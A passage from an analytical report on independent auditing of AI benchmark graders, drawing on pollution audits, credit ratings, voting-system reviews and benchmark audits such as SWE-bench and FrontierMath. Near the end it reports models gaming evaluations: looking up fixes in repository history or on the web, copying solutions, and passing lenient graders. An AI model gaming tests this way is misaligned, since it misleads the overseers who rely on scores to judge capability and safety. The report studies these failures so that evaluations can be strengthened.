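Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the researchers' own network, gives the fall as 28%. This result is less secure than the one on honesty. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so an honest report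 posed little risk to other plants. An honest review of a grader will likewise change little if nobody acts on it.

### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four parts separately, and they argue that some parts would not work alone. A fixed fee would not stop plants from seeking lenient auditors if they could still choose their own. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the work.

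When the bonus for accuracy began at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This is some evidence that the bonus made a difference, but it may not explain the whole jump, because the researchers also reassigned auditors to plants that year and more audit firms took part.

The bonus was also too small to make honest auditing profitable by itself. Doing the work properly cost an estimated 26,000 rupees more per audit than inventing the readings, while the highest fee was only 17,500 rupees above the lowest. Auditors earned nothing extra for accuracy in the first year, yet those in the new system were already reporting much higher pollution than those in the old one. They probably expected to lose future work or certification if the repeat visits exposed them. Auditors in the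 old system also reported more accurately after a surprise visit to one of their plants, which tentatively supports this explanation.

A reform in Italy gives better evidence on the choice of auditor. Mayors used to appoint the auditors of their towns' accounts, but in 2011 the country began to assign auditors at random. Because the reform took effect gradually, Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that had switched with towns that had not. Finances improved in the towns that switched, especially where mayors had been most likely to influence the auditors. The gains were also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so skill still mattered when auditors were chosen independently.

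### Checking a reviewer's work

Auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution, but many of them did not measure it or did not report what they found. A code reviewer can be honest and hard-working and still miss half of the defects, so the 80% fall in false reports does not predict how much recall would rise if AI companies stopped choosing their own reviewers.

This also makes repeat checks harder to use. A second pollution reading indicates fairly well whether the first was honest. But if a grader has 20 defects and two honest reviewers each independently find half of them, the second will find about five that the first missed. A client who cut the first reviewer's fee for those five would be punishing normal performance.

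The client could detect a careless firm only by comparing the firm's results with those of other firms over many reviews, or by giving several firms code with the same seeded defects. If the client pays reviewers for finding seeded defects, they may learn to look for the kinds that people plant.

### Factory audits

Brands that buy from factories abroad often order audits of working conditions there, and either the brand or the factory may pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all by one large auditing firm, at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid (5.9 per audit instead of 6.5).

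Nobody assigned the payer at random, but the researchers compared audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories can't explain the result. People at the auditing firm also told them that the brands nearly always decided who paid and did not base the decision on a factory's record. A factory that pays for its own audit might still prepare for it better, so auditors may have reported fewer violations partly because there were fewer to find.

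The difference is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, possibly because the factories paid for audits that a brand had ordered and so had less power to reward a lenient auditor with more work. If so, who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

Features of the audit team mattered about as much as who paid for the audit. Teams reported 4% fewer violations when one member had audited the factory before. Each extra training course that the best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so about four extra courses would offset the effect of who paid.

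The result for returning auditors seems to conflict with the one from Chromium OS, where reviewers who knew a file well caught more security defects. But Chromium OS reviewers did not depend on the file's author for their next contract, and familiarity probably helps more in reviewing code than in inspecting a factory. A company that wants both familiarity with the code and independence could keep one reviewer from the previous audit and replace the others.

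### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Today the borrower, known as the issuer, usually pays for the rating. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

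When only Moody's charged bond issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating, which is what a conflict of interest would produce.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and reaches a more favourable conclusion. After the change, agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies that charged investors. The paper suggests this is because agencies got more private information about a company when they had a contract with it.

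Both findings can be true, because an agency can rate bonds slightly too generously and still become better at telling which ones are likely to default. Similarly, an auditor paid by an AI company may be reluctant to call an evaluation worthless, but it can question the developers and read code that no outsider has seen.

The conflict may have been more harmful in later years. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* summarises a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Between 2000 and 2008, Moody's earned the most from rating structured products, such as securities backed by mortgages, and these products defaulted unusually often at every rating level. Public-sector bonds earned it the least and defaulted much less often. But some of the difference may reflect the 2008 financial crisis, which centred on mortgage securities and which few people predicted, whoever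 paid them.

### Reputation and liability

Supporters of client-paid auditing argue that an auditor's approval is worth buying only if other people trust it. A firm that approves bad work will eventually lose its reputation, and a court may make it pay for the damage.

The Gujarat market gives this argument limited support. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that some client-paid auditors performed well. These auditors seemed to earn more, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties. The paper suggests that good auditors stayed in business by using their reputation to shield selected clients from the regulator. However, auditors across the market still reported 29% of readings falsely.

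Reputation gives auditors a reason to be careful only if someone discovers their mistakes. Everyone can see that a credit rating agency was wrong when a company it rated highly goes bankrupt. But if a reviewer approves a grader that counts crashes as passes, the mistake may never be discovered, because nobody knows the correct score. Reputation is therefore likely to be a weaker incentive for reviewers of evaluation code than for rating agencies.

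Legal liability may make reviewers more cautious without making them more accurate. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 significantly increased the liability of American rating agencies (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*). In the journal version, Dimitrov and colleagues found no evidence that ratings became more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades than before. The agencies may also have become cautious because the financial crisis had just damaged their reputations.

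A reviewer who could be sued for missing a defect might respond in the same way, by reporting every doubtful line. This would protect the reviewer but leave developers to sort through many more false alarms. Catching more real defects might justify the extra work, but the ratings data contain no evidence that greater liability makes people better at their work.

### Laboratories and grants

Software vendors sometimes pay the laboratories that test their products, much as firms in Gujarat paid their auditors. In California's 2007 review, experts working for the state found elementary flaws in voting machines that vendor-paid laboratories had passed. This is what one would expect if payment affects what testers report, but the two groups also had different tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to money.

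Open-source projects often have little money for audits, but a foundation or government can give a grant to pay for one. The project then has no reason to choose the cheapest reviewer, and the reviewer can report freely if future work depends on the funder rather than the project. However, a single grant doesn't pay for repairs or for a review of the next version. Grants would also suit the public evaluation harnesses that many AI researchers share, since no single user has much reason to pay for checking them.

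### Swiss electronic voting

Swiss law requires the makers of electronic voting systems that cantons use on a large enough scale to publish their code free of charge. Anyone may run the code, study it and publish the results.

In 2018 Swiss Post proposed sVote 2.1, a voting system made by Scytl, for use by up to 100% of voters in the cantons that wanted it. The system produced mathematical proofs that it had recorded and counted the votes correctly, which an auditor's program could check without learning how anyone voted. In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues found several independent ways to manipulate votes and still produce a proof that passed this check, which was meant to catch errors.

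Several of the errors came from using a sound method in conditions where it was no longer sound. One type of proof is reliable only if whoever makes it cannot choose the claim afterwards, but in sVote a cheating program could. A separate security document described what appears to be a safe version of the proof that the system had decrypted votes correctly, but the specification and the code used an unsafe one. A reviewer who read only the security document would have missed the error.

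An earlier version of sVote had one of the weaknesses, and several cantons had already used that version in binding elections. A system in the Australian state of New South Wales had another. After the findings, Switzerland used no version of sVote in its May 2019 referendum or its October 2019 federal elections.

Haines and colleagues credit Switzerland's publication law for their discoveries. They add that without legal protection for open analysis, only people who would exploit such flaws in secret have an incentive to look for them. That goes too far, since the MIT researchers studied Voatz's app without the company's help. But those researchers had to guess what the server did, while Haines and colleagues could demonstrate attacks on the real code. Even the Swiss code was not entirely open, since Swiss Post attached a confidentiality agreement to it. Haines and colleagues worked from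 copies that were circulating online.

### The cost of a bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each defect they report. Swiss Post later invited more than 1,500 people to a private programme for its voting system, which ran for nine months. Swiss Post's *Results from the private bug bounty programme* lists 39 reports:

| Type of report | Number | Total paid | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
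| Flaws in the cryptography | 2 | €47,500 | €23,750 |
| Minor problems with servers or code | 7 | €1,950 | about €280 |
| Rejected | 27 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Still under review | 3 | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |

Swiss Post paid an average of about €5,500 per accepted report, but that average isn't typical of either serious or minor defects, because 96% of the money went to reports of two serious flaws. One could have exposed the secret codes that voters use to check their votes, and the other could have let an attacker learn how someone voted without anyone noticing.

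The full cost was higher than the payments, which don't include the time spent examining the 27 reports that turned out to be wrong or impossible to reproduce. Only a quarter of the reports with a decision were real, compared with 71% of the Ibadan students' reports. People have little reason to hold back a doubtful report when sending it is free and might earn them thousands of euros. Much of the participants' work was also unpaid, since most of those invited earned nothing.

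A few specialists mattered more than the size of the crowd. Thomas Haines, who had helped analyse sVote, reported one of the two serious flaws, and three researchers at a French laboratory reported the other. The minor reports were about problems such as an outdated software library and missing protection against forged email, which a general security tester can recognise without understanding elections.

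An AI company that offered a bounty for defects in its graders would probably receive a similar mixture of reports. It would have to base the reward on how much a defect changes the score, or people would concentrate on typos in the task descriptions. It would also have to give participants the code and some graded answers. If a bounty produces no reports, the code may be sound, the reward may be too low, or nobody with the right skills may have looked.

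### Published code in Estonia

Publishing source code can achieve little by itself, as Estonia's internet voting system, IVXV, shows. Estonians cast more than half of their votes in the 2023 parliamentary election through IVXV. Most of its source code had been public for over five years when Sutopo, Haines and Roenne examined it in *On the Auditability of the Estonian IVXV System*, but they found little sign that anyone had studied how the code implemented the cryptography.

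The researchers also found the code hard to audit. The documentation did not make clear which parts of the system voters had to trust, so a reviewer could not be sure what counted as a defect. The source code of the program people used to vote was not public. They could not build the complete system, so they had to write small tests for separate parts of it.

They nevertheless found a serious flaw. An encrypted vote in IVXV has two parts, and the system needs both to count it. Voters could use a phone app to check that the server had stored the right choice, but the app checked only one part. A malicious voting program could put a mismatched value in the other part, and the app would still show the correct choice even though the system would later discard the vote as invalid. IVXV's maintainers said this had not happened in any election.

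Developers wrote the Android and iPhone versions of the app in different programming languages, but both had the same flaw because they followed the same design. Sutopo and colleagues thought a quick review of an adequate specification would have exposed the flaw without anyone having to read the code.

The contrast with Switzerland does not isolate the effect of publication laws, because Swiss Post also paid for reports of defects, its system attracted international attention, and differences in the code may have made flaws easier to find. Haines took part in both the Swiss and the Estonian analyses, which suggests that very few people are able and willing to do this work. Publishing an evaluation harness will not increase their number, but a written specification and a version that runs on an ordinary computer would let each of them check more in the same time.

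### What each arrangement buys

A review can fail because the reviewers are unwilling to report a defect, put in too little effort, lack the skill to recognise it, or never see the code or results that would reveal it. Each arrangement deals with some of these causes and leaves others alone:

| Arrangement | Willingness to report | Effort | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays the reviewer | Weakened by the hope of repeat work | Depends on the fee | Company can hire specialists | Potentially the best, if the company cooperates |
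| Independent body assigns the reviewer for a fixed fee | Stronger | Fee can cover the work but doesn't ensure it | Depends on who is on the list | Needs a rule that makes the company cooperate |
| Repeat checks and pay for accuracy | Stronger | Stronger | Little direct effect | No effect |
| Greater legal liability | Stronger, but with more false alarms | Uncertain | No clear effect | No effect |
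| Grant from a third party | Stronger if the funder chooses the reviewer | Depends on the size of the grant | Funder can hire specialists | Good for public code |
| Bug bounty | Strong | Goes where the rewards are | Can attract rare specialists | Only what the company releases |
| Published code | Strong, if the law protects critics | Nobody has to look | Open to any expert | Good only if outsiders can understand and run the code |

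The entries for assignment and repeat checks rest mainly on evidence from Gujarat and Italy, where nobody was reviewing software. They are most relevant where a reviewer can find a defect but might prefer not to. If reviewers miss a crash bug because they never consider what the test program prints, changing who pays them won't help, but better questions or a sample of graded answers might.

An AI company could pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. Since 2015, Gujarat has used software to assign auditors to plants at random across the state, and the plants pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL. An AI company could pay a set fee to an outside body, which would choose among firms with the right skills and security arrangements. The company would still control access to the code, so the agreement would have to specify, before the review began, which files, logs and staff the reviewers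 could see.

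## Second audits of AI benchmarks and their graders

Many AI benchmarks are public, and several have had more than one review, so they show what reviewers of evaluation code miss in practice. If a later audit finds defects in tasks that earlier reviewers approved, those reviewers missed at least that many.

If reviewers approve 100 tasks and auditors later find that 15 of them are flawed, the first review missed at least 15 flawed tasks. If the auditors find only half of the flawed tasks, the true number is about 30, and it is higher if both groups tend to overlook the same flaws. Capture-recapture can't estimate how many flawed tasks remain, because it relies on overlap between the two groups' findings, and the auditors see only the tasks that the first reviewers approved.

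The floor also depends on both groups defining a flaw the same way. Auditors with a stricter standard will reject tasks that the first reviewers knowingly accepted. Auditors also have evidence that the first reviewers often lacked, because by then AI models have attempted the tasks many times and some of their correct answers have been marked wrong.

### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench took its problems from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. To grade a repair, the harness runs the tests that a project's developers wrote for their own fix, along with older tests to check that nothing else broke. The model never sees these tests. Since the developers wrote the new tests for one particular fix, a different fix can be correct and still fail.

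In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three developers examining each one separately. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that could reject valid solutions, and that OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the problem description did not specify. In another 26, the tests checked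 for features that the description did not mention. The remaining seven had other faults.

In one problem, the tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. A model that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails before any test runs. In another problem, the tests cover three bugs that the project's developers had fixed at once, but the description covers only one of them.

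The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which a strong model kept failing and which were therefore the most likely to have impossible tests. The rate for the whole benchmark is at least 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. Few of the other 362 problems can have tests that reject every reasonable solution, since o3 solved them consistently. They could more easily have tests that accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failures would not reveal. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate study that found such tests in 26 of the 500.

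The 2024 screening looks better if the discarded problems are counted as catches. If all of the roughly 1,160 discarded problems were flawed, the developers missed at least 82 others, so their recall was at most 93%. It was probably lower, because cautious reviewers would also have discarded many sound problems. Discarding 68% of the problems at random would have removed about 68% of the flawed ones. A team that needs to keep most of its tasks can't get high recall by discarding so many.

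### SWE-Bench Pro

After its second audit, OpenAI advised other companies to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review that began with an automated filter, which read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then examined the flagged tasks in parallel. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own views before seeing the automated analysis.

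| | AI agents with a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all tasks where the main fault was tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, but this figure measures agreement on the type of fault, not on whether a task was broken. The totals imply that between 163 and 200 tasks are on both lists, so the agents caught between 65% and 80% of the tasks that the engineers judged broken.

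The groups differed most on tests that check too little and so produce false passes, which the engineers named as the main fault more than twice as often. When a test demands an unmentioned function name, an AI agent can examine the failed attempts, but a test that checks too little gives it only passes to examine.

Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the share of broken tasks could be above 34%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes an account by someone who audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower, but it doesn't count tests that accept wrong answers.

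OpenAI has an interest in these results, because removing tasks that its models fail makes the models look better. But outsiders can check the two examples from SWE-bench Verified, and an automated audit by another research group flagged both without access to OpenAI's findings.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI commissioned them from professional mathematicians, with funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). A second review of a random subsample then found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

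In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them before it published new scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the outcome a month later:

| Part of the benchmark | Problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
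|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Chance can't explain the difference between 1 in 20 and 42%. If 42% of the problems had errors in 2024, a random sample of 20 would have included at most one of them less than once in a thousand tries. The benchmark grew after that review, and the newer problems may have had more errors. The 2024 reviewers may also have counted fewer kinds of fault as errors. Still, it is hard to explain the whole gap unless they also missed many errors.

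The difficulty of the problems probably contributed. A reviewer who can't spend two days solving a problem from scratch has to follow the author's solution, and may accept the author's mistake. By 2026, AI models could attempt the problems, and when several attempts produce the same answer but it differs from the key, there is reason to recheck the key. A team could check its own harness in the same way, by reading the tasks where strong models give the same answer and the grader marks it wrong.

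### Defects in code, questions and answer keys

These audits found faults in code, in the wording of questions and in answer keys. A reviewer who received only the code could not have found the faults in wording or answer keys.

A fault in a problem statement can take more work to repair than a fault in a grader. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one of each, both fixed in January 2026. For the grader fault, Epoch AI regraded the models' saved answers and found that five versions of OpenAI's models had solved the problem. For the fault in the problem statement, the saved answers were useless, so Epoch AI had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10%, and only two solved it. In a separate set of sample problems, Epoch AI found a misstated problem for which several models had been marked wrong after correctly answering the question as written.

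Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, present a more detailed classification, which they developed for BenchGuard, a tool that uses AI models to audit benchmarks. It has four categories and 14 subcategories:

| Category | Subcategories | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 3 | Wrong logic, wrong handling of data, wrong output format |
| Evaluation | 5 | Biased judge model, grading that doesn't match the instructions, missing checks, wrong tolerances, results that vary between runs |
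| Instructions | 3 | Missing requirements, contradictions, impossible tasks |
| Environment | 3 | Missing software, wrong file paths, too few computing resources |

Many faults are hard to assign to one category because each part of the task looks fine on its own. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the instructions require the model to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures. The grader checks for ordinary names such as "Foscarnet", so it rejects an answer that follows the instructions. In another task, the reference solution reads a different data file from the one named in the instructions.

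ScienceAgentBench's developers put its 102 tasks through several rounds of checks, some by nine subject experts, but later confirmed 12 defects that BenchGuard had found. Tu and colleagues think that people who build a benchmark become attached to their own solution and stop noticing the choices it depends on. A reviewer who knows the code well could also overlook those choices, while an outsider trying to solve the task from the instructions alone would soon notice any missing information.

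These faults, like the errors between the Space Shuttle's two programs, are easy to miss when different people check different parts. An outside reviewer therefore needs the grader's code, the task instructions, the reference solutions and a working environment.

### Auditing by execution

An auditor can also test a grader by giving it answers that are already known to be right or wrong. This requires little or no reading of the grader's code:

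| Answer given to the grader | Correct verdict | What the opposite verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | The grader or its environment is broken |
| Nothing at all | Fail | The grader doesn't check that any work was done |
| A near-miss, such as a booking for the wrong day | Fail | A check is missing or too loose |
| The reference solution with one piece removed | Fail | No test covers that piece |
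| A correct answer in different words, or with a harmless extra step | Pass | The grader is too strict |

The invented grader, which counts crashes as passes, would handle the first two answers correctly. The unmodified software still has its bug, so at least one test prints "FAILED". But if the auditor deletes a line from the reference solution that the program needs to start, the test program crashes and the grader records a pass. An auditor who tried a few such deletions would probably find the grader's bug in minutes, while a careful reader could miss it.

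Zhang and colleagues used this method on the official graders of several benchmarks. Their main aim was to have AI models write new graders, and they needed reliable verdicts to compare them with. The results for four benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks audited | Confirmed by running the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional and scientific work on a computer | 82 | 27 accept a wrong answer or reject a right one |
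| τ²-bench | Customer service for an airline and a bank | 146 | 57 can't reliably tell a correct run from an incomplete or empty one |
| DeepSWE | Long programming tasks | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas | Use of outside tools | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |

About a third of the tasks in the first three benchmarks have a grader that failed at least one of these checks. DeepSWE's result is the most surprising, because Zhang and colleagues considered its graders the strongest they examined. DeepSWE's developers had written the graders by hand to accept any program that completes the task.

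In 24 of the τ²-bench tasks, the agent should change nothing in the company's database, for example because the customer wants something the rules forbid. The grader compares the database before and after, so an agent that does nothing passes that comparison. On 23 of those tasks there is no other check, so the idle agent gets full marks. The graders for another 33 tasks reject an idle agent but accept at least one near-miss. On average, they catch only 53% of the near-misses.

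MCP-Atlas uses a single AI model to judge all 500 tasks, so any weakness in that judge affects the whole benchmark. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but the judge failed answers 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers 6% off on 40. A code reviewer would find nothing wrong, because the instructions state the rule correctly and the model misapplies it.

For Agents' Last Exam, an AI auditor read about 43,000 lines of grading code and reported 723 suspected defects. A second AI model tried to refute each report and rejected any that were open to doubt, leaving 158. The researchers ran test cases for 70 of these and confirmed 36. Two reports were false, one test would not run, and the other 31 tests were inconclusive because even the reference solution fell short of full marks when the researchers ran it. The count of 27 defective tasks is therefore a minimum. If every report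 that survived the refutation were right, the count would be 62.

One confirmed defect is in a task about moving customer records between databases. The grader compares five totals and never checks which customer a transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks when every transaction goes to "unknown customer". Another grader checks a medical statistics program by searching its text for five patterns, and passes a version that replaces the patients' survival times with random numbers.

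One weakness of the method is that removing part of a solution doesn't always make it wrong. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that 34 of those 44 still met every requirement, often because the missing part only printed a message. Someone has to check each surprising verdict by hand, or the audit will report many defects that don't exist.

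Wrong answers are much easier to generate automatically than unusual right ones. Zhang and colleagues ran the graders for 140 SWE-bench Verified problems on the reference solution, an empty answer and, where they could build one, a reference solution with one line missing. Two problems had unstable verdicts, and the graders for the other 138 judged every answer correctly. Yet OpenAI's engineers had found serious flaws in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Most of those flaws were tests that reject correct repairs, which none of the three answers could reveal.

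What auditors find depends largely on how they look. OpenAI started from tasks that a model had failed and mostly found graders that were too strict. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested graders with wrong answers and concluded that official graders are more often too lenient. A team that wants to find both kinds of error should read a sample of rejected answers and also test the grader with wrong ones.

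### AI audits compared with human judgement

Large human audits are expensive. The 2024 screening of SWE-bench required about 5,100 reviews, and the engineers' part of the SWE-Bench Pro audit required 1,430. Using five AI models to audit 50 bioinformatics tasks with BenchGuard cost less than $15.

Those tasks came from BIXBench, and experts had already revised 17 of them, fixing 24 separate issues by Tu and colleagues' count. The experts worked independently of BenchGuard, so their list is a fair test of its recall. The best single model found 13 of the 24 issues exactly, or 54%. The five models together found 20, or 83%. They would have found about 95% if their misses had been independent. The models therefore missed some of the same issues, as the theory of easy and hard defects predicts.

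On the revised tasks, 39% of the best model's findings exactly matched an issue on the experts' list, and 68% matched at least partly. Tu and colleagues point out that these figures are not precision, since the experts missed defects too. In one task, the reference program drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models flagged this, but the experts did not. However, of the 272 findings that matched nothing on the list, the researchers judged only 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies, and these fell into five distinct groups. Most of the 272 were warnings or minor suggestions. Sorting them took less than an hour, so the low precision added little work.

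Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran a similar tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The tool reported at least one major issue, meaning one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. People checked 56 of the major issues, from 12 widely used benchmarks, and fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%.

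The tool's precision of 73% suggests that the true share of tasks with a major issue might be nearer a fifth than the reported 25.7%, but the defects it missed would raise that share. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed their own repairs without knowing about the audit. Wang and colleagues divided these repairs into 21 issues, of which the tool had found 14 exactly and another three in part. If it misses a third of the real issues elsewhere too, 25.7% may be close to the true share.

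The tool flagged 42.2% of tasks in safety and alignment benchmarks, compared with 14.1% in coding benchmarks. About half of the issues in the safety benchmarks concerned the grading, whereas 65% of those in mathematics concerned the instructions. Safety benchmarks often need another model to judge open-ended answers, and an auditor can question such a judge more easily than a numerical answer key. The people who checked the tool's findings sampled only the 12 benchmarks, so its precision on safety benchmarks in general is uncertain.

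### What transcripts reveal

Reading transcripts reveals defects that are not visible in the task files. Wang and colleagues ran their tool on eight benchmarks twice, once with only the task files and once with transcripts of what AI agents had done. With the transcripts, the share of tasks in which the tool found a major issue was 8.5 percentage points higher on average. Only 53% of the major issues it found with the transcripts were also rated major without them. Some of that disagreement may be ordinary variation between two runs of an AI auditor, but some is to be expected, because missing software and changes in the environment show up only when something runs. The tool more often noticed ambiguous descriptions when it read the files alone.

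Human reviewers checked 25 major issues that the tool had found in SWE-bench Verified using transcripts, and fully confirmed 92% of them. The rate was 73% for audits without transcripts, though the two samples came from different benchmarks. Transcripts can show a correct repair failing a test, which is strong evidence that the test is bad. Without transcripts, an auditor can only guess that such a repair might exist.

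In BenchGuard, giving the models the agents' programs and results had more mixed effects. On ScienceAgentBench, it raised the share of the 12 known defects that GPT-5.4 found from 58% to 83%, and the other models improved or stayed the same. On BIXBench, it helped some models and not others.

Reviewers can also learn from transcripts how a model reached a correct answer, which they can't tell from the grader's code or the score. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, searched transcripts for cheating, and Hyrax (2026) reports a similar exercise by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor built an agent to read transcripts from SWE-Bench Pro and found that the model Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix, either in the project's history or on the web, in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

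Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking them lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could solve most of those tasks by itself. Counting suspicious transcripts would have greatly exaggerated how much looking up fixes affected the score. An auditor who finds such a shortcut should close it and rerun the evaluation before saying how much it mattered.

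### Effects on scores, rankings and decisions

The defects changed scores. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks with issues, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Removing tasks that nobody can solve inevitably raises the average, and an auditor who reads failed attempts might be too ready to blame the task. Wang and colleagues tested for this bias and concluded that agents' failures did not drive the extra findings. FrontierMath scores also rose after the corrections, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's digest of Epoch AI's announcements.

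Flawed tests can also change what a high score means. If none of the 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified can be solved fairly, a model can fairly score at most 83.6%, and the best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's chain of thought shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. On such problems, a model can score higher because it saw the answer in training. On some harnesses, a model can score points without solving any tasks.

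Rankings changed less consistently. Wang and colleagues found that removing flawed tasks reordered some models on public leaderboards, while the FrontierMath rankings stayed broadly similar. A defect that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their order, but a single fault can affect models unequally. Only OpenAI's models gained from the repaired grader in January 2026. Each problem in the private part of FrontierMath's Tier 4 was worth about two percentage points, which could easily decide the order of two models with close scores.

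The audits changed which benchmarks people use. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro about five months after making it. By then Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

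There is less evidence about decisions on the models themselves. OpenAI uses coding scores to track abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out when a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that faulty evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety, but it does not name a release or safeguard that a faulty score affected. A grader that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is. In a test of hacking skill, that error could lead a company to leave out safeguards the model needs.

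Lenient graders are more dangerous in training than in evaluation. *Every benchmark is broken*, another LessWrong post, points out that training environments are built much like benchmarks. The graders in these environments probably have similar defects, but far fewer outsiders can look for them. Popular benchmarks have had thousands of users and several published audits, so a company's private evaluations could well have a larger share of flawed tasks.

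## Incident reports on training and monitoring code at AI companies

Outsiders have audited the popular benchmarks but can't read a company's private reward code or monitors, so most of what the public knows about defects in that code comes from the companies themselves. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported defects that had got past their own checks and into the training or testing of leading models.

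Incident reports are good evidence of what kinds of mistake get past review, but not of how often this happens. A company that catches a faulty grader before a training run will usually fix it and publish nothing, so most successful reviews go unreported, as do defects that nobody has noticed. A company that has reported no incidents may have sound code or may never have looked for defects. For example, when Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for exposing chains of thought to its reward code, it praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake. OpenAI later built a tool to look for the mistake and found it in its own past training runs.

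### Why developers keep the chain of thought out of the reward

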